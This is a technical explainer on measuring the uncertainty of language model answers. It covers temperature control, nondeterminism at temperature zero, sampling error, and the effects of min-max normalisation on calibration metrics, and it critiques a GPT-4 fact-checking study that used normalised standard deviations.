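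The advantage of mixing temperatures also varied by model and subject. For Falcon-40B on mathematics, mixing temperatures gave one form of semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 at the single temperature that had worked best elsewhere. For Mistral-7B on biology, the fixed temperature did better, with 0.72 compared with 0.68 for mixing.

The experiments did not include standard deviation, but mixing temperatures can make a standard deviation of zero more common. In the example with ratings of 0 and 100, five samples at temperature 1 are all the same 59% of the time. With the five mixed temperatures, this rises to 83%, because the three lowest temperatures hardly ever produce the less likely rating. Mixing also replaces the choice of a single temperature with the choice of a range.

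Raising the temperature to get more spread can also make the answers worse. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* distinguishes models that keep their accuracy at higher temperatures from fragile ones that don't. For a fragile model, some of the extra spread would come from errors that the higher temperature caused.

### Services that fix the temperature

Users of the leading commercial models increasingly can't choose the temperature. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, calls this a retreat from sampling control. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic's service returns an error for any temperature other than the default, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ignores the setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs users to remove temperature from requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". Researchers can therefore set the temperature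 of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only by turning reasoning off, and they can't set it at all for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't offer "none".

OpenAI also tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on. Repeated sampling then becomes the main way to estimate the distribution of the model's answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* recommends recording the reasoning effort with the samples because it is often the only such setting still available.

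*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, describes temperature settings that fail without an error message. OpenAI's API rejects requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models, but the same requests succeed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting a temperature for its reasoning model has no effect and produces no error. A paper could therefore report a temperature of zero for samples drawn at some other value.

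Leaving the temperature unset is also a mistake. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined the code of a safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which one model grades another's answers as pass or fail. The code never set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and borderline answers passed on some runs and failed on others.

Models can restrict only part of the temperature range. Kimi K2.6 rejected a temperature of zero in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports a minimum of 1 for the GPT-5 models it tested, while GPT-4.1 could run at zero. Each model graded the programming homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1's confidence labels never changed between runs, but 7.9% of GPT-5's and 9.7% of GPT-5 mini's did. Temperature is a likely cause, but the models also differ in other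 ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

A researcher can still rank questions by spread when a model's temperature is fixed, because all the questions share the same setting. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, built their system on GPT-5 mini with its temperature fixed at 1. They argue that the method doesn't need a particular temperature, only sampling that is neither deterministic nor excessively noisy. Comparing standard deviations between providers is riskier, because equal temperatures don't make two models equally variable.

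### Variation at temperature zero

A temperature of zero is supposed to make the model choose the most probable token every time, yet identical requests can still return different answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one the model chooses.

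Batching changes the order in which numbers are added, and the order affects the sum only because of rounding. Batching and rounding are therefore two parts of one explanation for the variation, although *GYROval* attributes it to batching rather than to rounding.

Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can diverge. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical when the software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch, but such software can reduce a server's output by about a third. Small differences can grow larger over long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on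 the type and number of processors and the batch size.

Models running on a researcher's own machine are easier to control. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, run-to-run variation at temperature zero disappeared for three of four local models but remained for the fourth and for a model hosted by an outside company.

At temperature zero, a model's answers usually vary little between identical runs, but they can vary a lot on close decisions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude models as judges of other models' answers at temperature zero. The rate at which their verdicts changed between identical runs ranged from 0.13% for a Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On close calls, the rate was about 40%.

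The standard deviation at temperature zero can therefore indicate a near-tie, but not ordinary uncertainty. In the example where one rating is nine times as probable as the other, rounding would almost never change the answer, so the standard deviation would be about zero instead of 30. The standard deviation at temperature zero also depends on how busy the server is, which has nothing to do with the question.

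### Sampling error

A standard deviation computed from a few answers is only an estimate of the one that unlimited sampling would give. If the answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², the quantity (K − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with mean K − 1 and variance 2(K − 1). The relative error of s² is therefore √(2/(K − 1)). Taking a square root roughly halves a small relative error, so

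$$\text{relative error of } s \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}$$

This is 35% for five samples and 24% for ten. Getting it down to 10% takes 51 samples.

The five truth ratings in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 7.9. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 4.7 to 22.7. Small samples affect rankings a little less. If the true standard deviations for two questions are 5 and 10, five samples of each put them in the wrong order about 10% of the time, and ten samples of each do so about 2.5% of the time.

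The standard deviation is harder to estimate when ratings jump between two values. If the model gives 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the true standard deviation is 30, but five samples can't produce an estimate close to that. All five agree 59% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. One differs from the other four 33% of the time, giving 45, and they split three to two the remaining 8% of the time, giving 55. Even with ten samples, all of them agree 35% of the time.

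A rule for when to stop sampling can turn this noise into false confidence. Izzard and colleagues collect between five and 20 answers for each fact about an ingredient and stop when a confidence score reaches 0.9. For a yes-or-no question the score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of answers in the majority, so five matching answers give a score of 1. If the model's true split is 90 to 10, the score should be 0.8, which is below the threshold, but 59% of the time the first five answers all match and the question passes immediately.

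Small samples also exaggerate the differences between prompts, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* warns. An average of K answers has a sampling variance of σ²/K, which adds to any real variance between prompts. With σ = 30 and K = 5, the sampling variance is 180, so the averages would have a standard deviation of about 13 across prompts even if every prompt had the same effect.

### Duplicate samples and beam search

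Much of the compute used in repeated sampling produces answers the model has already given. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a small Gemma model. When answers were short, 30% to 50% were duplicates.

Their alternative is beam search. At each step, the model keeps the M most probable partial answers, extends them, and again keeps the best M. It ends with M different answers and the probability of each. Fadeeva and colleagues then weight each answer by its share of the total probability of the M answers:

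$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j}$$

The result has no sampling noise, but it ignores every answer outside the M. It provably has a lower mean squared error than the sampling estimate whenever the M answers cover more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the total probability, which is 84% for ten answers. About 23% of the trivia questions met this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and beam search improved results more widely across six sets of questions.

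Fadeeva and colleagues applied these weights to measures of similarity in meaning, but the same weights would also work for a standard deviation. In the example with two possible ratings, beam search would find both, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the standard deviation would be exactly 30 without sampling. This method requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that don't provide them.

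Deleting duplicates from an ordinary sample removes information about how likely each answer is. If nine of ten ratings are 100 and one is 0, the repetition shows that 100 is much more likely. Keeping one copy of each would treat the two ratings as equally likely.

Beam search does little about self-consistent errors. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne, and assigns Canberra a probability of 0.9. All five sampled answers are Canberra, which gives a confidence of 1, and beam search lowers it only to 0.9.

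### A single extreme answer

Standard deviation squares each distance from the mean, so one answer far from the others can dominate it. Izzard and colleagues give the example of five answers for the protein in 100 grams of chicken breast: 31, 29, 32, 30 and 280 grams. The mean is 80.4 and the standard deviation is 112. Without the last answer, the standard deviation is 1.3.

They prefer the median absolute deviation. The median answer is 31, the distances from it are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 249, and the median of those distances is 1, so the answer that is 249 away has almost no effect. They multiply the result by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, then divide by the median answer to get 0.048. Dividing by the median lets them compare grams of protein with milligrams of calcium, but it fails when the median is zero.

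The same resistance is a drawback when ratings fall into two groups. If a model rates a statement 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0, the median is 100 and three of the five distances from it are zero, so the median absolute deviation is zero. The standard deviation is 55. The better measure depends on whether the unusual answers are slips, like the 280 grams, or signs of real doubt.

### Limits on a bounded scale

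On a scale with fixed ends, the mean limits how large the standard deviation can be. Let X be a rating between a and b, with mean μ. Neither b − X nor X − a can be negative, so their product can't be either. Taking the expected value gives

$$E[(b-X)(X-a)] = (b-\mu)(\mu-a) - \text{Var}(X) \ge 0$$

and therefore

$$\text{Var}(X) \le (b-\mu)(\mu-a)$$

The limit is reached when every rating is at one end of the scale or the other.

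| Mean rating, from 0 to 100 | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 40 |
| 90 | 30 |
| 95 | 22 |
| 99 | 10 |

These limits apply to the model's full distribution and to samples whose standard deviation is calculated with divisor K. With divisor K − 1, the limit for five samples is 12% higher.

When ratings average near an end of the scale, their standard deviation is low partly because the scale limits how far they can spread. If a model is usually right when it gives extreme ratings, the standard deviation will tend to be lower for correct verdicts even if repetition adds no information. The distance between the average rating and 50 might then predict errors just as well, and a rough version of it needs only one rating instead of five. An experiment on truth ratings should compare this distance with the standard deviation.

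The standard deviation also depends on how finely the answer scale is divided. Ratings of 72, 78, 80, 84 and 88 out of 100 have a standard deviation of 6.1. If they are converted to a scale from 0 to 5 and rounded to whole numbers, all five become 4 and the standard deviation is zero. A model asked to use the coarser scale might not give exactly these rounded ratings, but it would have fewer values for expressing small differences.

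### Spread and the final verdict

Many applications turn the rating into a verdict, for example by calling a statement true if it scores above 50. The standard deviation doesn't measure whether repeated ratings fall on the same side of that threshold. Ratings of 45 and 55 give opposite verdicts with a standard deviation of only 7, while ratings of 5 and 35 both mean "false" despite a standard deviation of 21.

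How easily a verdict flips depends on both the standard deviation and the distance between the mean rating and the threshold. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.9, and the threshold is 50. With a mean of 80, the threshold is 3.8 standard deviations away, so almost no ratings would cross it. With a mean of 55, about 26% would. This is why the judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* and the pass-or-fail grader that Tamba examined were least stable on close calls.

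A researcher who cares only about the verdict can convert each rating to "true" or "false" and count how many verdicts agree. However, the majority verdict can differ from the verdict based on the mean rating. Ratings of 55, 55, 55, 0 and 0 give three verdicts of "true", but their mean is 33, which would count as "false".

### Are the distances between ratings meaningful?

The grading benchmark's objection to arithmetic on grades also applies to truth ratings if their scale is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the ratings matters. "Mostly true" ranks above "half true", which ranks above "mostly false", but the two steps may not be equal.

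The assumed spacing between labels can determine which statement looks more uncertain. Suppose a five-step scale from "false" to "true" has the codes 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A model's ratings of one statement are evenly split between "false" and "half true", and its ratings of another are evenly split between "half true" and "mostly true". With divisor K, the standard deviations are 25 and 12.5. If the codes are instead 0, 10, 20, 80 and 100, with the labels in the same order, the standard deviations become 10 and 30. The second statement now looks more uncertain, although the model's answers are the same.

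A scale from 0 to 100 looks more like a true measurement, but whether it is one depends on the prompt. Scores of 70 and 80 have definite meanings if the model is asked for the probability that a statement is true, but they may not if it is asked "how true" the statement is. Even with probabilities, there is more than one way to measure distance. The gap between 89% and 99% is the same as the gap between 50% and 60% in percentage points, but about six times as large in log-odds.

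Entropy does not assume equal steps between ratings because it ignores the distances between them. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts ignoring distances as a limitation. Quantiles are a compromise because they use the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps. For instance, a researcher could report that the middle half of the ratings runs from "half true" to "mostly true".

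Standard deviation can be useful in practice even if the steps between labels aren't equal. If it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones on a test set, it has predictive value. But the result depends on the numbers assigned to the labels, so a different coding could give a different AUROC.

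## What does min-max normalisation do to an uncertainty score?

A standard deviation in rating points and an entropy have different units, so researchers who want to compare or combine them often put both on a scale from 0 to 1. Min-max normalisation does this by subtracting the smallest score in a set and dividing by the range:

$$u_i' = \frac{u_i-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}$$

Suppose a model's truth ratings for five statements, A to E, have standard deviations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 40. The range is 38, so D's score becomes (8 − 2)/38 = 0.16. The researcher also has the model judge each statement "true", "half true" or "false" ten times, and computes a disagreement score, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one.

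| Statement | Standard deviation | Normalised | Normalised without E | Disagreement | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| C | 6 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| D | 8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| E | 40 | 1 | – | 0.6 | 1 |

Standard deviation and disagreement rank the statements identically, but D's normalised score is 0.16 by standard deviation and 0.83 by disagreement. A rule that flags every normalised score above 0.5 flags only E by standard deviation, but C, D and E by disagreement. If the researcher drops E and rescales both scores, the rule flags C and D by either score, so the first result doesn't show that disagreement is the more cautious score.

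### The case for rescaling

A researcher can apply min-max normalisation without labels showing which answers are right. The method also removes the units, so the researcher can average scores that started on different scales.

Min-max normalisation is a linear function with a positive slope, so it keeps the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The gap between D and E is 16 times the gap between C and D both before and after rescaling. Normalisation does change the ratios between scores. D's standard deviation is twice B's, but its normalised score is three times B's.

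The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists min-max normalisation as a simple form of calibration, alongside methods such as isotonic regression that learn from labelled answers. It uses "calibration" broadly, for any mapping of raw scores to a common interval. Min-max normalisation is not calibration in the stricter sense of agreement between confidence and observed frequency.

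*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes raw uncertainty scores as good for ranking but confusing for users. It calls rescaling "normalisation" if the method uses only the scores and "calibration" if it also uses the quality of the outputs. An earlier paper on the underlying software, *LM-Polygraph* (2023), describes a chat demo that shows a confidence score beside each answer. It reports trying linear scaling by the largest value in a validation set, then switching to a score that estimates the quality of the output.

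### Dependence on the other questions

The model's ratings of D are the same whether or not E is in the set, but D's normalised standard deviation is 0.16 with E and 1 without it. Every normalised score depends on the lowest and highest scores in the set, which are often the least typical. One ambiguous question or badly parsed answer can produce a score so high that it pushes all the others towards zero.

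The range also tends to widen as the set grows, because a new question can extend it but never shrink it. For example, if standard deviations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, most are small and a few are large. The expected range for N questions is

$$5\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

which is 14 points for 10 questions, 26 for 100 and 37 for 1,000. With typical bounds, a question with a standard deviation of 10 would score about 0.67 in the smallest set, 0.38 in the middle one and 0.27 in the largest. Normalised scores from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even if the questions are equally difficult.

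If all the scores are close together, rescaling magnifies the differences. Standard deviations of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 become 0, 0.5 and 1. With five samples per question, the sampling error of each standard deviation is about 35%, so differences this small are almost certainly noise.

To normalise the score for a new question, the researcher must first decide which bounds to use. With the bounds of 2 and 40 from the example, a standard deviation of 50 would become 1.26 and a standard deviation of 1 would become −0.03. The researcher can cut these off at 1 and 0, or recompute the bounds and change every earlier score. Rescaling therefore does little to show whether a standard deviation is large. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Model for Uncertainty Aware Graph Processing* that a standard deviation comes with no reference point for what counts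 as large, and they looked for one in a separate validation set.

The formula fails if all the scores are equal, or if there is only one score, because it then divides zero by zero. Some software returns 0 in this case, so a set of statements that all have a standard deviation of 40 would appear to have no uncertainty. Equal scores are likely in small batches. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, all five sampled answers agreed in 81% of cases, so five cases drawn at random would all have zero spread about 35% of the time.

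### Choosing and clipping the bounds

*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes bounds based on theoretical limits from bounds based on the values observed in the data. With theoretical limits, a question's normalised score doesn't depend on the other questions in the set. The largest possible standard deviation of five ratings from 0 to 100 is 54.8 (with divisor K − 1). With bounds of 0 and 54.8, the standard deviations of A to E become 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.73, each a fraction of the largest possible standard deviation.

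Theoretical limits aren't always available, since some common uncertainty scores, such as the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, have no upper limit. Using theoretical limits can also leave most scores close to zero, as it does here, although that does reflect how small those spreads are on the rating scale.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) takes the bounds from training data and uses them to normalise the test scores. It first trims the most extreme training scores so that outliers don't set the bounds. Because the bounds are fixed, a new question's normalised score doesn't depend on the other questions in the test set, but the bounds may fit poorly if the question comes from a different subject than the training data.

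*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) clips the scores before applying min-max normalisation. It lowers every score above the test set's 98th percentile to that value. On a set of 500 questions, about ten then share the top score, so clipping loses the order among them. The effect on AUROC is negligible. One of the paper's datasets has 395 right answers and 105 wrong ones, which gives 41,475 right–wrong pairs, and ties among ten questions can affect at most 25 of them.

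Clipping works less well on small sets. The 98th percentile of the five standard deviations in the example is 37.4 by the usual interpolation, so D's score rises only from 0.16 to 0.17. Clipping also fails if more than 2% of the scores are extreme, because the 98th percentile is then itself extreme. Using the 95th or 99th percentile would give different scores, so a paper should state which percentile it used.

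### Why the result is not a probability

Min-max normalisation uses no information about errors, so a score of 0.16 can't be read as a 16% chance of error. Statements A to E would get the same scores whether the model was right about all five or wrong about all five. The statement with the largest spread always gets 1, which as a probability would mean certain error, and the one with the smallest always gets 0.

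Removing E also lowers the mean confidence, even though E is the least certain statement. If confidence is one minus the normalised standard deviation, the mean is 0.74 for all five statements and 0.50 without E.

Hobelsberger and colleagues' test of a small Llama model on four sets of questions illustrates how much this can matter. One of their scores was the negative log-probability of the whole answer, which they clipped, rescaled and subtracted from 1 to get a confidence score. On yes-or-no questions, mean confidence was 58.7% and accuracy was 79.0%, a gap of 0.203, which was also the expected calibration error (ECE).

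ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because it adds up the gaps in all the bins without letting positive and negative ones cancel. Here the overall gap accounts for the entire ECE, and it depends heavily on the upper bound. If the upper bound had been twice as far from the minimum, the normalised uncertainties would have been about half as large and the mean confidence about 79%, almost equal to the accuracy. Gaps in individual bins might still have kept ECE above zero. The reported ECE of 0.203 therefore reflects the choice of bounds as well as the model's uncertainty.

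Rescaling can discard a probability that already existed. If the model gives a one-word answer a probability of 0.5, the negative log-probability is 0.69. If 0.69 is the upper bound, min-max normalisation turns the model's 50% into a confidence of zero.

### Which measures change

Min-max normalisation doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Rank correlation also stays the same, because it measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the errors. Linear correlation doesn't change either if there is no clipping, because the rescaling is linear. Discarding the most uncertain 10% of answers removes the same answers before and after rescaling.

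ECE and the Brier score change because they use the size of each confidence score. Suppose the model is right about A and C and wrong about B and D. The table shows results for only these four statements, first with E included when setting the bounds and then without it. ECE uses one bin above 0.5 and one below.

| Bounds | Confidence in A, B, C and D | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
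| 2 and 40 | 1, 0.95, 0.89, 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 8 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The Brier score nearly halves, although the model, its answers and the four standard deviations are all the same.

Even AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the questions are normalised with the same bounds. Suppose a second set of statements has standard deviations of 20, 30 and 40, and the researcher normalises each set separately before pooling them. In the set without E, D has a standard deviation of 8 and a score of 1. The statement with a standard deviation of 20 has a score of 0, so it now ranks as more certain than D. Pooling can therefore change AUROC even though the order within each set stays the same.

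Using a fixed threshold is another problem. Kang and colleagues note that measures which rely on one, such as accuracy in detecting errors, vary with the scaling of the scores. Hobelsberger and colleagues accepted only answers with a normalised confidence above 0.8. Their raw score multiplied an answer's negative log-probability by how much the answer differed in meaning from ten sampled ones. On reading comprehension, the threshold retained 72% of answers and raised accuracy from 89.0% to 96.0%. On yes-or-no questions, it retained only 33% and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 90.9%. But each dataset had its own bounds, so a confidence of 0.8 corresponded to a different raw score in each.

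Comparing a normalised score's ECE with that of a score already between 0 and 1 may be unfair. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, the scores with the best ECE were consistently ones that needed rescaling. The researchers then rescaled every score, including those already between 0 and 1. Entropy and perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text) still had the best ECE, but rescaling also improved the ECE of the scores that hadn't needed it.

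Researchers turn uncertainty into confidence in a separate step, by subtracting the normalised score from 1. A paper should state whether it does this, since its notation may not show whether a high score means uncertainty or confidence. Hobelsberger and colleagues, for example, use the same symbol for the average similarity between answers in one formula and the average dissimilarity in another. A reversed score is easy to notice on its own, because its AUROC usually falls below 0.5, but harder to notice inside a combined score, where an uncertainty score and a confidence score partly cancel each other.

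### Hidden weights in a combined score

Suppose a researcher combines two uncertainty scores, u and v, with weights $w_u$ and $w_v$ after normalising each. Write $R_u$ and $R_v$ for their ranges. The combined score is

$$w_u\frac{u-u_{\min}}{R_u}+w_v\frac{v-v_{\min}}{R_v} = \frac{w_u}{R_u}\,u+\frac{w_v}{R_v}\,v+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Each raw score's effective weight is its nominal weight divided by its range, so a single outlier that widens one score's range reduces that score's influence on every question.

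In the example, let u be the standard deviation and v the disagreement score, each with a nominal weight of 0.5. With E in the set, the effective weights are 0.5/38 = 0.013 for u and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for v, so increasing v by 0.1 has the same effect as increasing u by 6.3 points. Without E, the weights are 0.5/6 = 0.083 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the same increase in v has the same effect as increasing u by only 1.2 points.

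This can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the set also contains two more statements: F, with a standard deviation of 8 and disagreement of 0.2, and G, with a standard deviation of 4 and disagreement of 0.3. Neither changes the bounds.

| Statement | Combined score with E in the set | Combined score without E |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| G | 0.28 | 0.47 |

G looks more uncertain than F when E is in the set, and less uncertain when E is left out. Scores with fixed limits, such as agreement and stated confidence, avoid this dependence on the set if the researcher uses those limits as the bounds. Rescaling one score cannot change its AUROC, but rescaling two scores before adding them can change the AUROC of the sum.

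### Evidence from biometrics

Researchers in biometrics studied this problem before large language models existed. A system that identifies people by face, fingerprint and hand shape produces three matching scores in different units and has to combine them. *Integration of Multiple Cues in Biometric Systems* (Nandakumar, 2005) compared several ways of normalising such scores, using data from 100 users. It measured the share of genuine users the system accepted when it wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors. With fingerprints alone, that share was about 83.6%.

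| Normalisation | Sum of the three scores | Largest of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| No change of scale | 98.3% | 46.7% |
| Min-max | 97.8% | 67.0% |
| Z-score (mean and standard deviation) | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 84.5% | 83.7% |

Min-max normalisation worked well when the system added the face, hand and fingerprint scores, although the raw scores did slightly better because they were already comparable. It worked badly when the system used only the largest score, because equal values were not equally informative even after the scores had the same range. The rescaled face and hand scores tended to be higher than the fingerprint scores, so the system mostly ignored the fingerprints, which were its best source of evidence.

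Nandakumar explains the results for summed scores by the weight that each normalisation method implicitly gives to each score. The median absolute deviation of the fingerprint scores was very small, so dividing by it gave fingerprints a huge weight, and the combined system did little better than fingerprints alone. A method that resists outliers can therefore still lead to a poor combined score.

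The original data had no outliers, so Nandakumar added one, a score twice the previous maximum, to the fingerprint scores used to set the bounds. This reduced the recognition rate by 3–5%, with larger losses at stricter settings. Most impostors' fingerprint scores were close to zero, so doubling the maximum roughly halved the effective weight of the fingerprint scores. The outlier in the example with A to E is more severe, because it makes the range of the standard deviations more than six times as wide.

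*Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems* (Jain, Nandakumar and Ross, 2005), the published version of this work, also finds that min-max normalisation followed by a simple sum is among the best methods but is sensitive to outliers. The thesis and the article are therefore not independent evidence, and a test with an artificial outlier doesn't show how often such losses occur. The size of the loss is also little guide to what would happen with language models, whose uncertainty scores have different distributions, but the formula for the effective weights applies to any scores.

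Outliers don't always make a combined score worse. In a similar test with z-scores, adding a few very large fingerprint scores improved recognition, because fingerprints had too much weight before.

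## What did a study of normalised standard deviations in fact-checking show?

Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) used both the standard deviation of repeated answers and min-max normalisation in an early study of fact-checking, *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*. They wanted to know when to trust GPT-4's verdicts on political claims. They presented the work at a workshop in March 2024 and used GPT-4-0314, which is now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still worth examining closely because the standard deviation performed so badly.

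The claims came from LIAR, a collection of nearly 13,000 short political statements labelled on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Rivera and colleagues split the scale in the middle to get two classes. They asked GPT-4 to write an analysis of each statement and then rate its truth from 0 (definitively false) to 100 (definitively true). The ratings classified about 67% of statements correctly.

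### Six scores from the same ratings

For each statement, Rivera and colleagues sampled up to ten ratings and computed six scores from them:

- Self-consistency is the share of ratings equal to the most common one. (The printed formula would return the most common rating itself, but the description points to its share.)
- Their version of SelfCheckGPT, an existing method for detecting false outputs, is the share of ratings equal to a reference rating produced at temperature zero.
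- PredClassMargin is the gap between the most frequent and least frequent ratings, which probably means the gap between their shares.
- SampleAvgDev is the average distance of the ratings from 50.
- Normalised standard deviation is the standard deviation of the ratings.
- Deviation-Sum adds up the distances of the ratings from their own mean.

They then applied min-max normalisation to all six. The table gives the raw scores for two invented statements, both of which have a reference rating of 80.

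| Score | Ratings 80, 80, 80, 90, 70 | Ratings 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.6 | 0.6 | more agreement |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.6 | 0.6 | more agreement |
| PredClassMargin | 0.4 | 0.2 | more agreement |
| SampleAvgDev | 30 | 30 | ratings further from 50 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 32.9 | more spread |
| Deviation-Sum | 20 | 144 | more spread |

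SampleAvgDev measures how far the ratings are from 50 on average, not their spread, despite its name. The model contradicts itself on the second statement, but that statement gets the same score as the first because its ratings are as far from 50 on average. If all the ratings fall on the same side of 50, SampleAvgDev is the distance between their mean and 50. Rivera and colleagues justify it by the law of large numbers and describe it as using consistency, but averaging only makes the estimate of the distance from 50 more precise.

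Deviation-Sum is the average distance from the mean multiplied by K, the number of answers. Min-max normalisation removes the factor K, so this score nearly duplicates the standard deviation. Self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT treat answers of 80 and 85 as disagreeing just as much as answers of 0 and 100.

### Where the claim about variance comes from

Rivera and colleagues briefly justify using the standard deviation by writing that it "has been shown that variance can serve as an indicator for uncertainty", citing Lin and colleagues. They appear to rely on a passage that reports no experiment and only gives the definition mentioned earlier, in which variance measures the uncertainty of a bell-shaped distribution.

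Lin and colleagues tested other measures. They sampled up to 20 free-text answers to trivia and reading questions and measured how similar the answers were in wording or meaning. Several measures predicted errors well, which supports the general idea that dispersion is informative. But none was the standard deviation of a numerical rating, and the answers were not judgements about truth. The citation therefore establishes that variance measures dispersion, but how useful variance is for detecting GPT-4's mistakes on LIAR was still an open question.

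### The results

Rivera and colleagues evaluated the scores with ECE and the Brier score, using ten bins with equal numbers of statements for ECE. They also combined each score with the model's stated confidence. This hybrid follows Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, whose method, BSDetector, computes

$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta) S$$

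where O measures how well the sampled answers agree with a reference answer and S is the model's assessment of its own answer. Both rise with confidence. Chen and Mueller fixed β at 0.7 and judged the result by AUROC. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, the combined score reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for self-assessment and 0.66 for a simpler sampling method. Some of the gain came from asking for step-by-step explanations in the sampled answers, since AUROC fell to 0.84 without them.

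Rivera and colleagues replaced O with each of their six scores. For S, they showed GPT-4 its own analysis and rating and asked how certain it was, from 0 to 100. Chen and Mueller had used multiple-choice questions instead, because numerical confidence ratings were nearly always above 90. In the fact-checking study, most of the stated confidences were between 70 and 90.

The table shows the results for ten samples at temperature 1. Lower is better for both measures.

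| Score | ECE alone | Brier score alone | Weight in the hybrid | ECE of the hybrid | Brier score of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampleAvgDev | 0.139 | 0.291 | 0.9 | 0.076 | 0.334 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.330 |
| Self-consistency | 0.226 | 0.303 | 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
| PredClassMargin | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.4 | 0.131 | 0.316 |
| Normalised standard deviation | 0.361 | 0.421 | 0.8 | 0.112 | 0.322 |
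| Deviation-Sum | 0.376 | 0.423 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.321 |

The standard deviation alone did far worse than SampleAvgDev on both measures, and only Deviation-Sum did worse. Stated confidence alone had an ECE of 0.260 and a Brier score of 0.319.

Rivera and colleagues conclude that every score benefited from the hybrid, and they recommend the SampleAvgDev version. ECE improved for all six scores, but the Brier score got worse for three. SampleAvgDev's Brier score rose from 0.291, the best of the six, to 0.334, the worst. The weights also vary from 0.4 to 0.9. A weight chosen for its low ECE on the test statements will probably give a higher ECE on new ones.

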